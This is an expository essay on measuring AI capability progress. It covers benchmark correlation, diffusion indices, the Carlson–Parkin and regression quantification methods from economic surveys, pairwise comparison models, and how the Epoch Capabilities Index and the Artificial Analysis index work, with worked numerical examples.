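### The common factor in AI benchmarks

Scores on AI benchmarks are strongly correlated across models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Ninety-six model configurations (each one model at one effort setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks, which ranged from scientific knowledge to paid office work. The average rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.79. The first principal component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variance. If all pairs of benchmarks had the same correlation, the twelve would be worth about 1.3 independent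 benchmarks, the reciprocal of this share.

Other data give similar results, though the share of variance that one factor explains differs. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in ten benchmarks over 156 models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the first component at only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Its data were patchier, and it filled in missing scores from those of similar models. The share also depends on the statistical method. Principal component analysis treats all variance as shared, even measurement error, whereas a factor model gives each benchmark its own error term, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains.

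Choosing benchmarks from different domains helps only a little. In its Benchmarking Hub, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Even a correlation of 0.68 would limit the effective number of benchmarks to about 1.5.

The remaining differences between benchmarks are not all noise. Epoch AI's second component, which was on the edge of statistical significance, distinguished models that are good at multi-step tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. Most of these were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Zhu used other benchmarks to predict scores on four benchmarks of economically useful work. A simple average explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The improvement was statistically clear for linear models but disappeared for tree-based models, which fitted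 the data less well.

Epoch AI describes two possible causes of a common factor in benchmark scores. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that a better model is better at everything, or the abilities may be separate and developers may work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, so the common factor doesn't show which cause is right. In the second case, twenty improvements would reflect twenty separate efforts, though they could still all stop together if the money ran out.

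### Correlated levels and correlated changes

These figures should not be used directly in the formula for the effective number, because they describe how scores correlate across models, while a diffusion index counts changes over time. The two correlations can even have opposite signs. For example, if two benchmarks take turns improving, their scores can be positively correlated across models, because later models do better on both, while their changes in each period are negatively correlated.

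| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First benchmark | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Second benchmark | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The two benchmarks' scores have a correlation of 0.88 because both rise over the six years, but their yearly changes have a correlation of −1 because one benchmark improves only when the other does not.

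AI benchmarks have such a shared trend. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and capability over 757 models. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to correlate more strongly, since models far apart in time rank the same way on almost any test. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), the correlation between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was 0.72 over 34 models but above 0.87 within individual companies. The paper attributes the difference to each company's way of building models, but age could also explain it, since one company's models are mostly successive generations.

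Two studies removed the trend by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five benchmarks and 19 models, and Zhu used the leaderboard data.

| Share of the first component or factor | With the trend | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Krakauer, 19 models | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one entry per model | 90.2% | 66.1% |

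Krakauer's figures are shares of total variance, while Zhu's are shares of the variance common to three factors, so only the drops are comparable. Neither study measures the drop precisely. Zhu's 95 per cent interval for the 96 configurations runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Krakauer also found that the first component's share fell from 92 per cent for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024, but the later group had only four models.

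Even with the trend removed, these are correlations across models. A large model and a small one released on the same day will differ on nearly every test. Such differences produce a strong common factor but don't show whether benchmarks improve in the same years. Checking that requires data on how scores changed over time.

The published scores for the leading index in the second half of 1997 illustrate the calculation. Adding up the variances of the ten components' directional scores over the six months and dividing by 10² gives 0.070, the variance b would have if the components were independent. The actual variance of b was 0.085, so the effective number is 10 × 0.070/0.085, or about 8, and r is about 0.02. Six months is far too short for a reliable estimate. Most of these components grow with the economy over decades, so correlating their levels rather than their scores would have given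 a very different answer.

The calculation does not work for an indicator that improves in every period, as the money supply did, because its directional score has no variance. Many AI benchmarks have the same problem. An analyst can instead correlate the sizes of the gains to see whether the benchmarks have unusually good years together. If the record is too short for that, it is safer to show the margin of error for both a low and a high value of r. For twenty indicators, the effective number is about 4 if r is 0.2 and about 1.4 if r is 0.7.

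## Recovering magnitude from directional scores

A count of directions still carries some information about size. The larger the typical change is relative to the threshold, the fewer indicators will be counted as unchanged. Economists have used this relationship since the 1950s to estimate percentage changes from survey answers such as "prices will rise".

Zuckarelli (2015) points out in *A new method for quantification of qualitative expectations* that directions only put values in order, so every method of converting shares into magnitudes has to add information. The two main methods are the Carlson–Parkin method, which adds an assumption about how the changes are distributed, and regression, which relies on a record of past magnitudes.

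### The Carlson–Parkin method

In 1975, John Carlson and Michael Parkin published a method for estimating expected inflation from surveys that had asked only which direction people expected prices to move. The method assumes that the expected changes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that everyone uses the same thresholds, reporting a rise above c and a fall below −c.

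Let i and w again be the proportions improving and worsening, and let Φ⁻¹(p) be the point on the standard normal curve that has a proportion p of values below it. A proportion 1 − i of the changes lie below c, and a proportion w lie below −c, so

z₁ = Φ⁻¹(1 − i) = (c − μ)/σ

z₂ = Φ⁻¹(w) = (−c − μ)/σ

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes μ and gives the spread:

σ = 2c/(z₁ − z₂)

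Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ = −2μ/σ, and therefore the mean:

μ = −c × (z₁ + z₂)/(z₁ − z₂)

In the Richmond Fed example, 48 per cent of the 132 firms had more employees than the month before and 19 per cent had fewer. The unrounded shares give z₁ = 0.057 and z₂ = −0.880. The spread is then 2c/0.937, or 2.1c, and the mean is c × 0.823/0.937, or 0.88c. If firms ignore changes of less than 2 per cent (c = 2 per cent), average employment growth was about 1.8 per cent.

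The unchanged share matters a great deal here, although it has no effect on B once the difference between rises and falls is fixed.

| Improving / unchanged / worsening (%) | B | Mean | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 / 50 / 10 | 30 | 0.67c | 1.3c |
| 60 / 10 / 30 | 30 | 2.9c | 7.4c |
| 62.5 / 5 / 32.5 | 30 | 5.7c | 14.8c |

The lower two rows also show that a few answers can change the estimate a lot. In a survey of 200 firms, ten fewer "unchanged" answers would double the mean. D'Elia (2005) warns in *Using the results of qualitative surveys in quantitative analysis* that the method can give very volatile results when few answers are neutral.

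The estimated mean can fall when an indicator's score improves. With seven of twelve indicators improving, three unchanged and two worsening, the mean is 1.56c. If one of the worsening indicators had been unchanged instead, B would rise from 42 to 50, but the mean would drop to 1.36c. Fewer falls imply a narrower spread, which means the seven rises must also have been smaller. The method therefore breaks May's condition of positive responsiveness.

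### Setting the threshold

To convert the result from units of c into points or per cent, the author needs a value for c. Carlson and Parkin chose the value that makes the recovered changes correct on average over a past period:

c = (average actual change)/(average of μ/c)

If a group of benchmarks rose by 3 points a year on average, and the recovered means averaged 1.5c, then c is 2 points.

When the answers are forecasts, this amounts to assuming that people were right on average, and sometimes they weren't. *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method for the Quantification of Qualitative Inflation Expectations* (Henzel and Wollmershäuser, 2005) applied the method to experts' inflation forecasts from 1991 to 2004. It found a threshold of 0.27 percentage points for Germany, but negative thresholds, which make no sense, for the United States (−0.23), France (−0.61) and Britain (−0.94).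 In the early 1990s most of the American experts expected inflation to rise, and it fell, so the formula could make their forecasts correct on average only by reversing them.

Directional scores for past changes avoid this problem because they describe what happened. But if the actual changes average close to zero, c is the ratio of two very small numbers, and a little noise can change it greatly. *Assessing the Rationality of Survey Expectations* (Breitung, 2008) argues that the method is very imprecise in that case.

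### When the assumptions fail

A skewed distribution is probably the most serious problem for AI indicators, because a few indicators sometimes make enormous gains. In the example of the 132 firms, if every rise and every fall were 2c and the unchanged firms did not move, the true average would be 0.58c. If some of the rising firms, making up a tenth of all firms, had instead grown by 20c, the true average would be 2.4c. The method gives 0.88c in both cases because the shares of rising, falling and unchanged firms are the same.

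D'Elia argues that the assumed distribution has little effect on when the recovered series turns up or down, but can greatly change its level and how much it varies. He also shows that the ordinary net balance is a special case. If the changes are spread evenly over a range from μ − h to μ + h, with both thresholds inside it, then i − w = μ/h. So B is proportional to the average change as long as the range's width stays constant.

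The method can estimate the mean change accurately even when respondents use different thresholds, though it may overestimate the standard deviation. Suppose the changes have a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2, and that half the respondents use a threshold of 0.5 and the other half 3.5. About 35 per cent will then report a rise and 12 per cent a fall. With the average threshold of 2, the method gives a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 2.57.

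Asymmetry in the thresholds matters more. If people report a rise once it passes 1 point but a fall only once it passes 3, the range they call "unchanged" is centred on −1. Using the symmetric formula with c = 2 gives a mean that is 1 point too high.

The threshold can also change over time. In July 2004 Henzel and Wollmershäuser asked 437 experts how far inflation would have to rise or fall before they answered "higher" or "lower". In the usable answers, the threshold grew with inflation. The fitted line for rises was 0.27 + 0.153 × inflation, which gives a threshold of 0.6 points when inflation is 2 per cent and 1.8 points when it is 10 per cent. They could not reject the hypothesis that the thresholds for rises and falls were equal, although only about 60 per cent of the experts gave a symmetric range. People who judge AI progress may well behave similarly. If they got used to large gains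 and began to call moderate ones "unchanged", a method with a fixed c would miss part of an acceleration.

### The regression method

Oskar Anderson and Henri Theil, both writing in 1952 about the business survey of the Ifo Institute in Munich, supported the use of the net balance. In 1984 Hashem Pesaran replaced its +1 and −1 with sizes estimated from data:

average change = α × i − β × w

Here α is the average size of a rise and β the average size of a fall. This is the breadth and depth identity with both averages held constant. The author fits α and β to past periods for which both the shares and the true average change are available.

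Two periods are the minimum. Suppose 60 per cent of indicators rose and 20 per cent fell in the first year, and the average change was +1.8 points. In the second year 40 per cent rose, 40 per cent fell and the average was +0.4. The equations are

0.6α − 0.2β = 1.8

0.4α − 0.4β = 0.4

and the solution is α = 4 and β = 3. In a later year with the shares of the 132 firms, the estimate would be 4 × 0.477 − 3 × 0.189, or about +1.3 points. With a longer record, the author would use least squares.

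This method doesn't assume a bell curve or a common threshold, but it does assume that rises and falls keep the same average size, an assumption that failed for wages and for employment in 2020. Pesaran allowed for more complicated relationships, in which the sizes can vary. D'Elia adds that the shares improving and worsening usually move closely together, so the data may not show clearly how much of the change to attribute to each.

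### How accurate the methods are

The fairest test compares the recovered numbers with numbers given by the same people. In *Quantifying survey expectations*, Breitung and Schmeling (2013) used a survey in which stock market forecasters each gave both a direction and a figure. The numbers recovered with the Carlson–Parkin method had a "surprisingly weak correlation" with the forecasters' own figures. Breitung and Schmeling attribute this to thresholds that were asymmetric and shifted over time, and found that differences between forecasters played only a minor part.

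In *Quantifying survey expectations*, Lahiri and Zhao (2015) ran a similar test on American households, using the Michigan survey, which asks about inflation in both ways. They found strong evidence against four of the method's assumptions: that the threshold is constant, symmetric and the same for everyone, and that expectations are right on average. A model that relaxes these assumptions came closer to the households' own figures, and followed them well once Lahiri and Zhao also recalibrated it over time. In an earlier version, *Quantifying Heterogeneous Survey Expectations* (Lahiri and Zhao, 2013), the improvement was most notable in the 2008 recession.

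So the original method seems to recover individual magnitudes poorly. The better model, though, needs data on each respondent, and a diffusion index of a dozen indicators has no comparable data.

The method looks better for forecasting the economy. Vermeulen (2014), in *An evaluation of business survey indices for short-term forecasting*, used Ifo and ISM data to predict industrial production growth. Carlson–Parkin indices and ordinary balances did equally well during the Great Moderation, the calm decades before the 2008 crisis, but the Carlson–Parkin indices did better in more volatile periods. A likely reason is that B has little room left to fall in a deep slump, as in 2020.

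Zuckarelli tested an alternative on a survey of financial analysts from 2003 to 2014. For analysts who expected inflation to rise, he set the forecast to the average of the inflation rates from the previous four years that were above the current rate. For those who expected it to fall, he used the average of the rates below the current one.

| | Carlson–Parkin | Zuckarelli |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, United States (percentage points) | 1.12 | 1.01 |
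| Average error, euro area (percentage points) | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with inflation, United States | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with inflation, euro area | 0.27 | 0.62 |

These errors are measured against actual inflation, so they include both the analysts' forecasting mistakes and the errors introduced by the conversion. A method could score well by correcting bad forecasts, which is useful but different from recovering what the analysts expected.

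Neither Carlson–Parkin nor regression is clearly better in direct comparisons. Among the studies D'Elia reviews, one on British manufacturing found that no procedure was generally best, while one on Australian data favoured regressions that also account for earlier periods. He recommended such regressions for Italian surveys too, but found that the methods usually produced very similar ups and downs.

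### When nothing gets worse

The Carlson–Parkin formula fails if no indicator falls. A normal distribution always has some values below −c, so the share that fell, w, can't be exactly zero. If it is, z₂ is minus infinity and the mean becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. Letting w approach zero doesn't help, because the mean then approaches c and the spread approaches 0, whether 30 per cent of the indicators improved or 90 per cent.

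Henzel and Wollmershäuser use a makeshift correction. With n answers, they replace a zero share with 1/(2n + 1) and subtract the same amount from the opposite share. If all the answers agree, they subtract 1/(2n + 1) from the unanimous share and divide it equally between the other two. The estimated mean then comes mostly from the correction. For twelve indicators that all improved, the shares become 96 per cent improving, 2 per cent unchanged and 2 per cent worsening, which gives a mean of 12.6c. An equally reasonable split of 3 per cent unchanged and 1 per cent worsening would give 7.1c. With 24 indicators that all improved, their correction gives 16c.

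A single unanimous survey can distort a whole series. In July 1996, all 16 of the Italian experts expected inflation to fall. The Italian threshold was 0.65 with that survey included, after correction, and −8.19 without it, even though the data covered 13 years.

AI capability indicators are often in this position, and record scores always are. Regression still gives a finite answer. But if every indicator improves every year, i is always 1 and w is always 0, so the estimate every year is α, the average past gain.

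### Comparing systems in pairs

Direct comparisons between AI systems also give purely directional results, but together they can show how far apart the systems are. On Chatbot Arena, for example, people pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. One vote shows only which answer someone preferred, but over many votes on the same two systems, the share of wins indicates the distance between them.

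The usual tool is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a strength θ (theta) and assumes that

P(X beats Y) = exp(θ_X)/(exp(θ_X) + exp(θ_Y))

The probability that X beats Y divided by the probability that Y beats X gives the odds, and the natural logarithm of these odds is θ_X − θ_Y, the distance between the two systems. A simple way to include ties is to count each one as half a win for both systems.

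| 100 comparisons each | Wins / ties / losses | Wins with ties split | Odds | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X against Y | 60 / 20 / 20 | 70 to 30 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Y against Z | 50 / 20 / 30 | 60 to 40 | 1.50 | 0.41 |

If Z is placed at 0, Y is at 0.41 and X at 1.25, so the gap between X and Y is about twice the gap between Y and Z. The model also predicts a result for X against Z, which have never been compared directly. Multiplying the odds of X beating Y by the odds of Y beating Z gives 3.5, so X should beat Z 78 per cent of the time. Running the comparison would test this prediction.

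Another version of the model treats a tie as a difference too small to notice. The calculation is then the same as Carlson and Parkin's, including the threshold, except that it uses a slightly different bell curve. It gives distances of 0.90 and 0.42.

The upsets make this possible. If Y never beat X, the odds would be infinite and so would the distance, just as in an index where nothing falls. A diffusion index makes only one comparison per indicator, between this year's value and last year's. For record scores the later year never loses, so there are no upsets. With many systems and many overlapping comparisons, a weak system that never beats the best one will usually beat some middling system that does. All the distances are finite if, for every way of dividing the systems into two groups, at least one system in each group has beaten one in the other.

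A distance of 0.85 on this scale reflects how often people prefer one system's answers to another's, not how many more tasks the preferred system can do. The model also assumes that all the systems fit on one line. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 70 to 30, the model gives all three the same strength. The Epoch Capabilities Index, covered in the next section, also links systems through overlapping results, but it uses the benchmark scores themselves.

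### What to record

If an indicator has a numerical value, the author should record it from the start, with its unit and margin of error. The directional score can always be calculated from that value later, but estimating magnitude from directional scores requires all the assumptions above. There is no good reason to reduce benchmark scores to +1, 0 and −1 and then run the Carlson–Parkin method on them.

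Recovering magnitude makes sense for judgements that were directional from the outset. Suppose 20 experts compare this year's AI regulation with last year's, and 12 call it stronger, 6 unchanged and 2 weaker. The mean is 1.5c, so the average expert saw a change about one and a half times as large as the smallest they would report. The result is best left in units of c, because there is no record of the "true" strength of regulation from which to set the threshold. *quantification* (Zuckarelli, 2016), a free package for the statistical language R, does the Carlson–Parkin and regression calculations.

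A better questionnaire reduces the need for such assumptions. The author can ask the experts how large a change must be before they would report it, as Henzel and Wollmershäuser did, or let them choose between ranges instead of three directions. Since April 2004, households in Japan's monthly consumer survey have answered a question about future prices by choosing one of seven categories, some with stated boundaries, which lets economists re-estimate the threshold every month.

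## Building an index of AI capability

No organisation appears to publish a diffusion index of AI capability. The best-known summaries of AI progress all include the size of each change, not just its direction. A diffusion index therefore has to be built from public figures, and those for 2026 are less complete than the formula requires.

### Eight indicators over a year

The index below covers two half-years, autumn 2025 to spring 2026 and spring to autumn 2026. Few figures are published at exactly those times, so each comparison uses the figures published closest to them.

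The longest-running indicator comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and estimates the task length at which the system fails half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 5.3 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By May, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon scores +1 in the first half-year and is missing in the second.

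The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks on their own. Its spring 2026 results were above the earlier trend, which counts as +1. The table has no comparable figure for the autumn.

Two indicators describe how Anthropic uses its own models. The first is how much faster the company's staff think AI makes their coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites surveys in which this estimate rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that informal polls in October produced answers of up to 12 times. A highest answer can't be compared with an average, so there is no comparable figure for the six months after April. The second indicator is the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. By the company's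 own rating, it rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

GDP.pdf tests whether a model can answer professional questions about long documents. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported 33.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and 28.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has only 100 tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the earlier formula gives a threshold of about 9 points, or somewhat less because each model tried every task five times. The 5-point gain is below the threshold, so it scores 0.

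The other three are the overall index from Artificial Analysis, the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's tests of real research tasks. The best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 was 81 per cent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February OpenAI said the test no longer measured coding ability well, after an audit found faulty checks in many of the problems that models kept failing. The writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on the research tasks as flat, but others dispute that reading.

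| Indicator | Source | To spring 2026 | Score | To autumn 2026 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | METR | 5.3 to at least 16 hours | +1 | No reliable value | missing |
| Cyber tasks | UK AI Security Institute | Above trend | +1 | No comparable value | missing |
| Coding speed-up, staff estimate | Lifland and colleagues | 1.25 to 4 times | +1 | Different question | missing |
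| Research led by Claude | Anthropic | No earlier value | missing | Under 1% to 26% | +1 |
| GDP.pdf | Artificial Analysis | New test | missing | 28.2% to 33.2% | 0 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Artificial Analysis | Version changed | missing | 50 to 53 | +1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | AI Futures Project | 81%, then abandoned | missing | Abandoned | missing |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Naam | No earlier value | missing | Flat (disputed) | 0 |

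In the first half-year, all three indicators with a score improved, so D is 100. In the second, two improved and two were unchanged, so D is 75. No indicator has a score in both half-years, so the drop doesn't show that progress narrowed. If none of the missing indicators fell, D was between 69 and 100 in the first half-year and between 63 and 88 in the second.

Some of the scores are also weaker than they look. METR regarded the October polls as very weak evidence, and the April survey has some of the same problems, since people who feel they work faster may be wrong. The Artificial Analysis index includes GDP.pdf, so that test is slightly double-counted. The index's 3-point rise counts only provisionally as an improvement because it has no published margin of error.

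The Artificial Analysis row compares scores from the same version of the index. Claude Fable 5, from June, scored 50, and the leaders in September scored 53. Comparing the leading scores published over the summer would have shown a 10-point fall, caused entirely by new tests.

### Records and saturated tests

Even a complete table would have a structural fault. Most capability indicators are record scores, which can't fall. The share worsening, W, is then always 0, and the formula for D becomes

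D = 50 + I/2

where I is again the percentage improving. D can never be below 50. A purchasing manager would read a D of 56 as modest growth, but among eight records it means that one improved and seven stood still. A D of 50, normally the balance point, means that everything stopped.

One partial remedy is to follow each company's newest system instead of the record score, since a new release can be worse than the old one at some tasks. But companies tend to release models that beat their predecessors, so falls would still be rare.

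The second fault is that a test can no longer show progress once models solve nearly all of it. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. The original set had 50 problems, but the change could account for only a small part of the rise. From now on the test's directional score will be 0 however good the models become.

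Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years before it saturates, which is long enough for only two to six readings of a half-yearly index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise found that AI progress in 2025 was outpacing the tests built to measure it.

How the author treats saturated tests can affect the index more than progress itself does. For example, ten benchmarks might all rise at first, until six reach their ceiling while the other four keep rising.

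| Treatment of the six saturated tests | D |
| --- | --- |
| Keep them and score them 0 | 70 |
| Drop them | 100 |

Giving a score of 0 to tests that can no longer show improvement makes D fall, even though AI is still improving on all the others. Dropping those tests avoids the false fall, but the index then stays at 100 almost permanently. Replacing them with harder tests restores the number of indicators only after a delay, because a new test needs two readings before it has a direction.

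Dropping saturated tests is still the better choice, since a test at its ceiling can't detect improvement. The author should set the rule in advance, such as dropping a test once its best score is within one threshold of the highest achievable score.

### Coding the pace

The direction of most capability records is known in advance, so their speed is more informative. Each indicator can score +1 if it moved faster than a stated trend, 0 if it was on trend and −1 if it was slower. The diffusion index D can then vary over its full range again, and 50 means progress is as fast as expected.

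The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the next part explains, illustrates the calculation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses a trend of 15 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 17 points in about 13 months, or 15.7 points a year. This rate is only 5 per cent above the trend, so the index scores 0 with any reasonable threshold.

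The UK AI Security Institute's cyber results were above trend, so they score +1. METR's horizon has no readable value, so it scores 0. If Naam's reading is right, OpenAI's research tasks showed no change, which scored 0 under directional coding but scores −1 here because it is below a rising trend. These three scores give a D of 50. If Naam's reading is too doubtful to use, leaving out the research tasks gives a D of 75.

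The missing horizon could also have been above or below its trend, and the score for Epoch's index depends on which trend is used. Epoch AI found that its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, so a recent trend of 15 points a year implies an earlier one of about 8. The latest year scores +1 against the earlier trend.

| METR's horizon | Recent trend, Naam included | Recent trend, Naam left out | Older trend, Naam included | Older trend, Naam left out |
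| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | 50 | 75 | 67 | 100 |
| Faster than trend | 63 | 83 | 75 | 100 |
| On trend | 50 | 67 | 63 | 83 |
| Slower than trend | 38 | 50 | 50 | 67 |

The same year of evidence can give scores from 38 to 100. Four indicators are far too few, but adding more would not settle which trend to use. Comparing against the recent trend shows whether AI is speeding up now, while comparing against the older one shows whether AI is progressing faster than it was before 2024. An index that updates its trend every year will stop showing an acceleration once the faster pace becomes part of the trend, so it should also keep at least one fixed trend.

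METR's work inside Anthropic shows how sensitive an estimate of the pace of progress can be, even with good data. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, ending in late October 2026, examining internal records and interviewing about fifteen people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

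On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other defensible ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

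The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical error. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 also covers the analyst's choices, and its lower end would count as on trend under a 10 per cent threshold. METR also warns that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers easily checked tasks, which could overstate the real improvement.

The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.

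Epoch's index can be near its trend while Anthropic's measure is well above its own, because Epoch tracks the best public model from any company, while Anthropic includes its own models before release. Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's result because the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers.

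### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most developed alternative to counting how many indicators rise or fall. According to Epoch AI, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model and can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The method comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope a. The expected score s, as a share of the maximum, is

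s = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − d)))

A model scores 50 per cent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope of the benchmark's curve determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases from there. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep curve will saturate quickly, whereas a shallow one can distinguish models over a wider range of capability.

In an invented example of the linking, two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and three models have each taken one or both of them.

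| Model | Score on easy test | Score on hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 73% | not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | not taken | 73% |

C − d is the logarithm of the odds divided by the slope. Model A's odds on the easy test are 0.73/0.27, whose logarithm is about 1, so its capability is 10 points above that test's difficulty. Model B is 20 points above the easy test and 10 below the hard one, so the hard test is 30 points more difficult. Model C is 10 points above the hard test and therefore 40 above the easy one.

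Placing A at 130 puts the difficulty of the easy test at 120 and the hard test at 150, with B at 140 and C at 160. A and C have no test in common, so the 30-point gap between them can be calculated only because B took both tests.

With real data, the slopes are also unknown, and no set of values fits every score exactly. Epoch AI therefore uses Bayesian statistics to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a margin of uncertainty for each. The formula doesn't set the zero point or the size of a unit. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch set both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, a value of 150.

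This approach handles saturation better than counting directions does. If a new model reaches 180, its expected score on the easy test is 99.8 per cent, up from 98.2 for model C. A directional index would record that as unchanged. On the hard test the expected score rises from 73 to 95 per cent, and the estimate of capability depends mostly on that test.

A test measures most precisely near its own difficulty. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* makes this point by comparing benchmarks with measuring instruments. In the standard model, the information a test gives is proportional to a²s(1 − s), where a is the test's slope and s is the model's expected score. Both tests here have the same slope, so we can compare s(1 − s) alone. For model C it is 0.197 on the hard test and 0.018 on the easy one, so the hard test gives about eleven times as much information. ECI also loses precision if every test in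 the collection is too easy, so it can outlast any single benchmark only if people keep building harder ones.

### The acceleration of April 2024

ECI can also show a change in the speed of progress that a simple diffusion index would miss. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and the current score is 50 per cent, the score will rise to 69 per cent in a year if ECI grows by 8 points, and to 82 per cent if it grows by 15.

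| | Before April 2024 | After April 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI points a year | 8 | 15 |
| Score after one year, starting from 50% | 69% | 82% |
| Directional score | +1 | +1 |
| D, if all benchmarks behave like this | 100 | 100 |

Both gains are far above any reasonable threshold, so D is 100 in both periods. This is the case where only depth changes.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, looks for such a break by estimating every model's capability and then testing whether the estimates accelerate over time. Its method assumes that the pace changes on a single date. In Epoch AI's summary of the same title, the researchers say that real accelerations may be more gradual and need other methods. April 2024 is therefore best taken as an estimate of when the pace changed, not as evidence that the change was sudden.

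### Objections to a single scale

The strongest doubt about ECI is whether capability can be measured on a single dimension. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single difficulty value can be right for both. The paper uses four capability dimensions instead of one, keeps the same benchmarks, and adds human results.

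The objection has less force for comparisons between AI models, since one factor explains most of the differences between them. It matters more for estimating when AI will match people, because a model could pass the human level on the combined scale while still failing at things a child can do.

People can also disagree about which benchmarks to include. When Epoch AI introduced the index, its staff planned to let users choose their own subset, so that anyone who disagreed with the selection could see how much it affected the index. Benchmark scores from different sources may not be comparable, because the testers used different software or settings. Epoch lists better testing infrastructure among the improvements still needed.

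New data can also change the scores of older models. Epoch's earlier tables put GPT-4 at 125.8, while Globaia, an undated chart based on Epoch's data, puts it at 122 and the best model at 174. Subtracting GPT-4's earlier score from 174 would give a rise of 48 points instead of 52. An author who uses ECI should take every value from the same edition.

### How the Artificial Analysis index changes

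The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler, because it is a weighted average of test scores. Version 5.0.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

The weights differ within a category. In knowledge work, AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, makes up 15 per cent of the whole index, while GDP.pdf makes up 5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's 5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP.pdf would therefore add only 0.25 points to its total.

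AA-Briefcase has no percentage score. Models produce documents, and the company combines marks for correctness with comparisons between pairs of answers into an Elo rating, the kind of score used for chess players. It converts the rating to a scale from 0 to 1 with

(Elo − 500)/2000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5, which contributes 7.5 points to the index. An Elo rating can shift whenever new competitors arrive, so the company freezes each model's rating when it enters the index. As Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, points out, the rating displayed on the website can later drift away from the one in the official total.

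Changes to the tests are a larger problem for anyone following progress over time. At the start of 2026, version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, as *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports. By September the company had changed the tests again.

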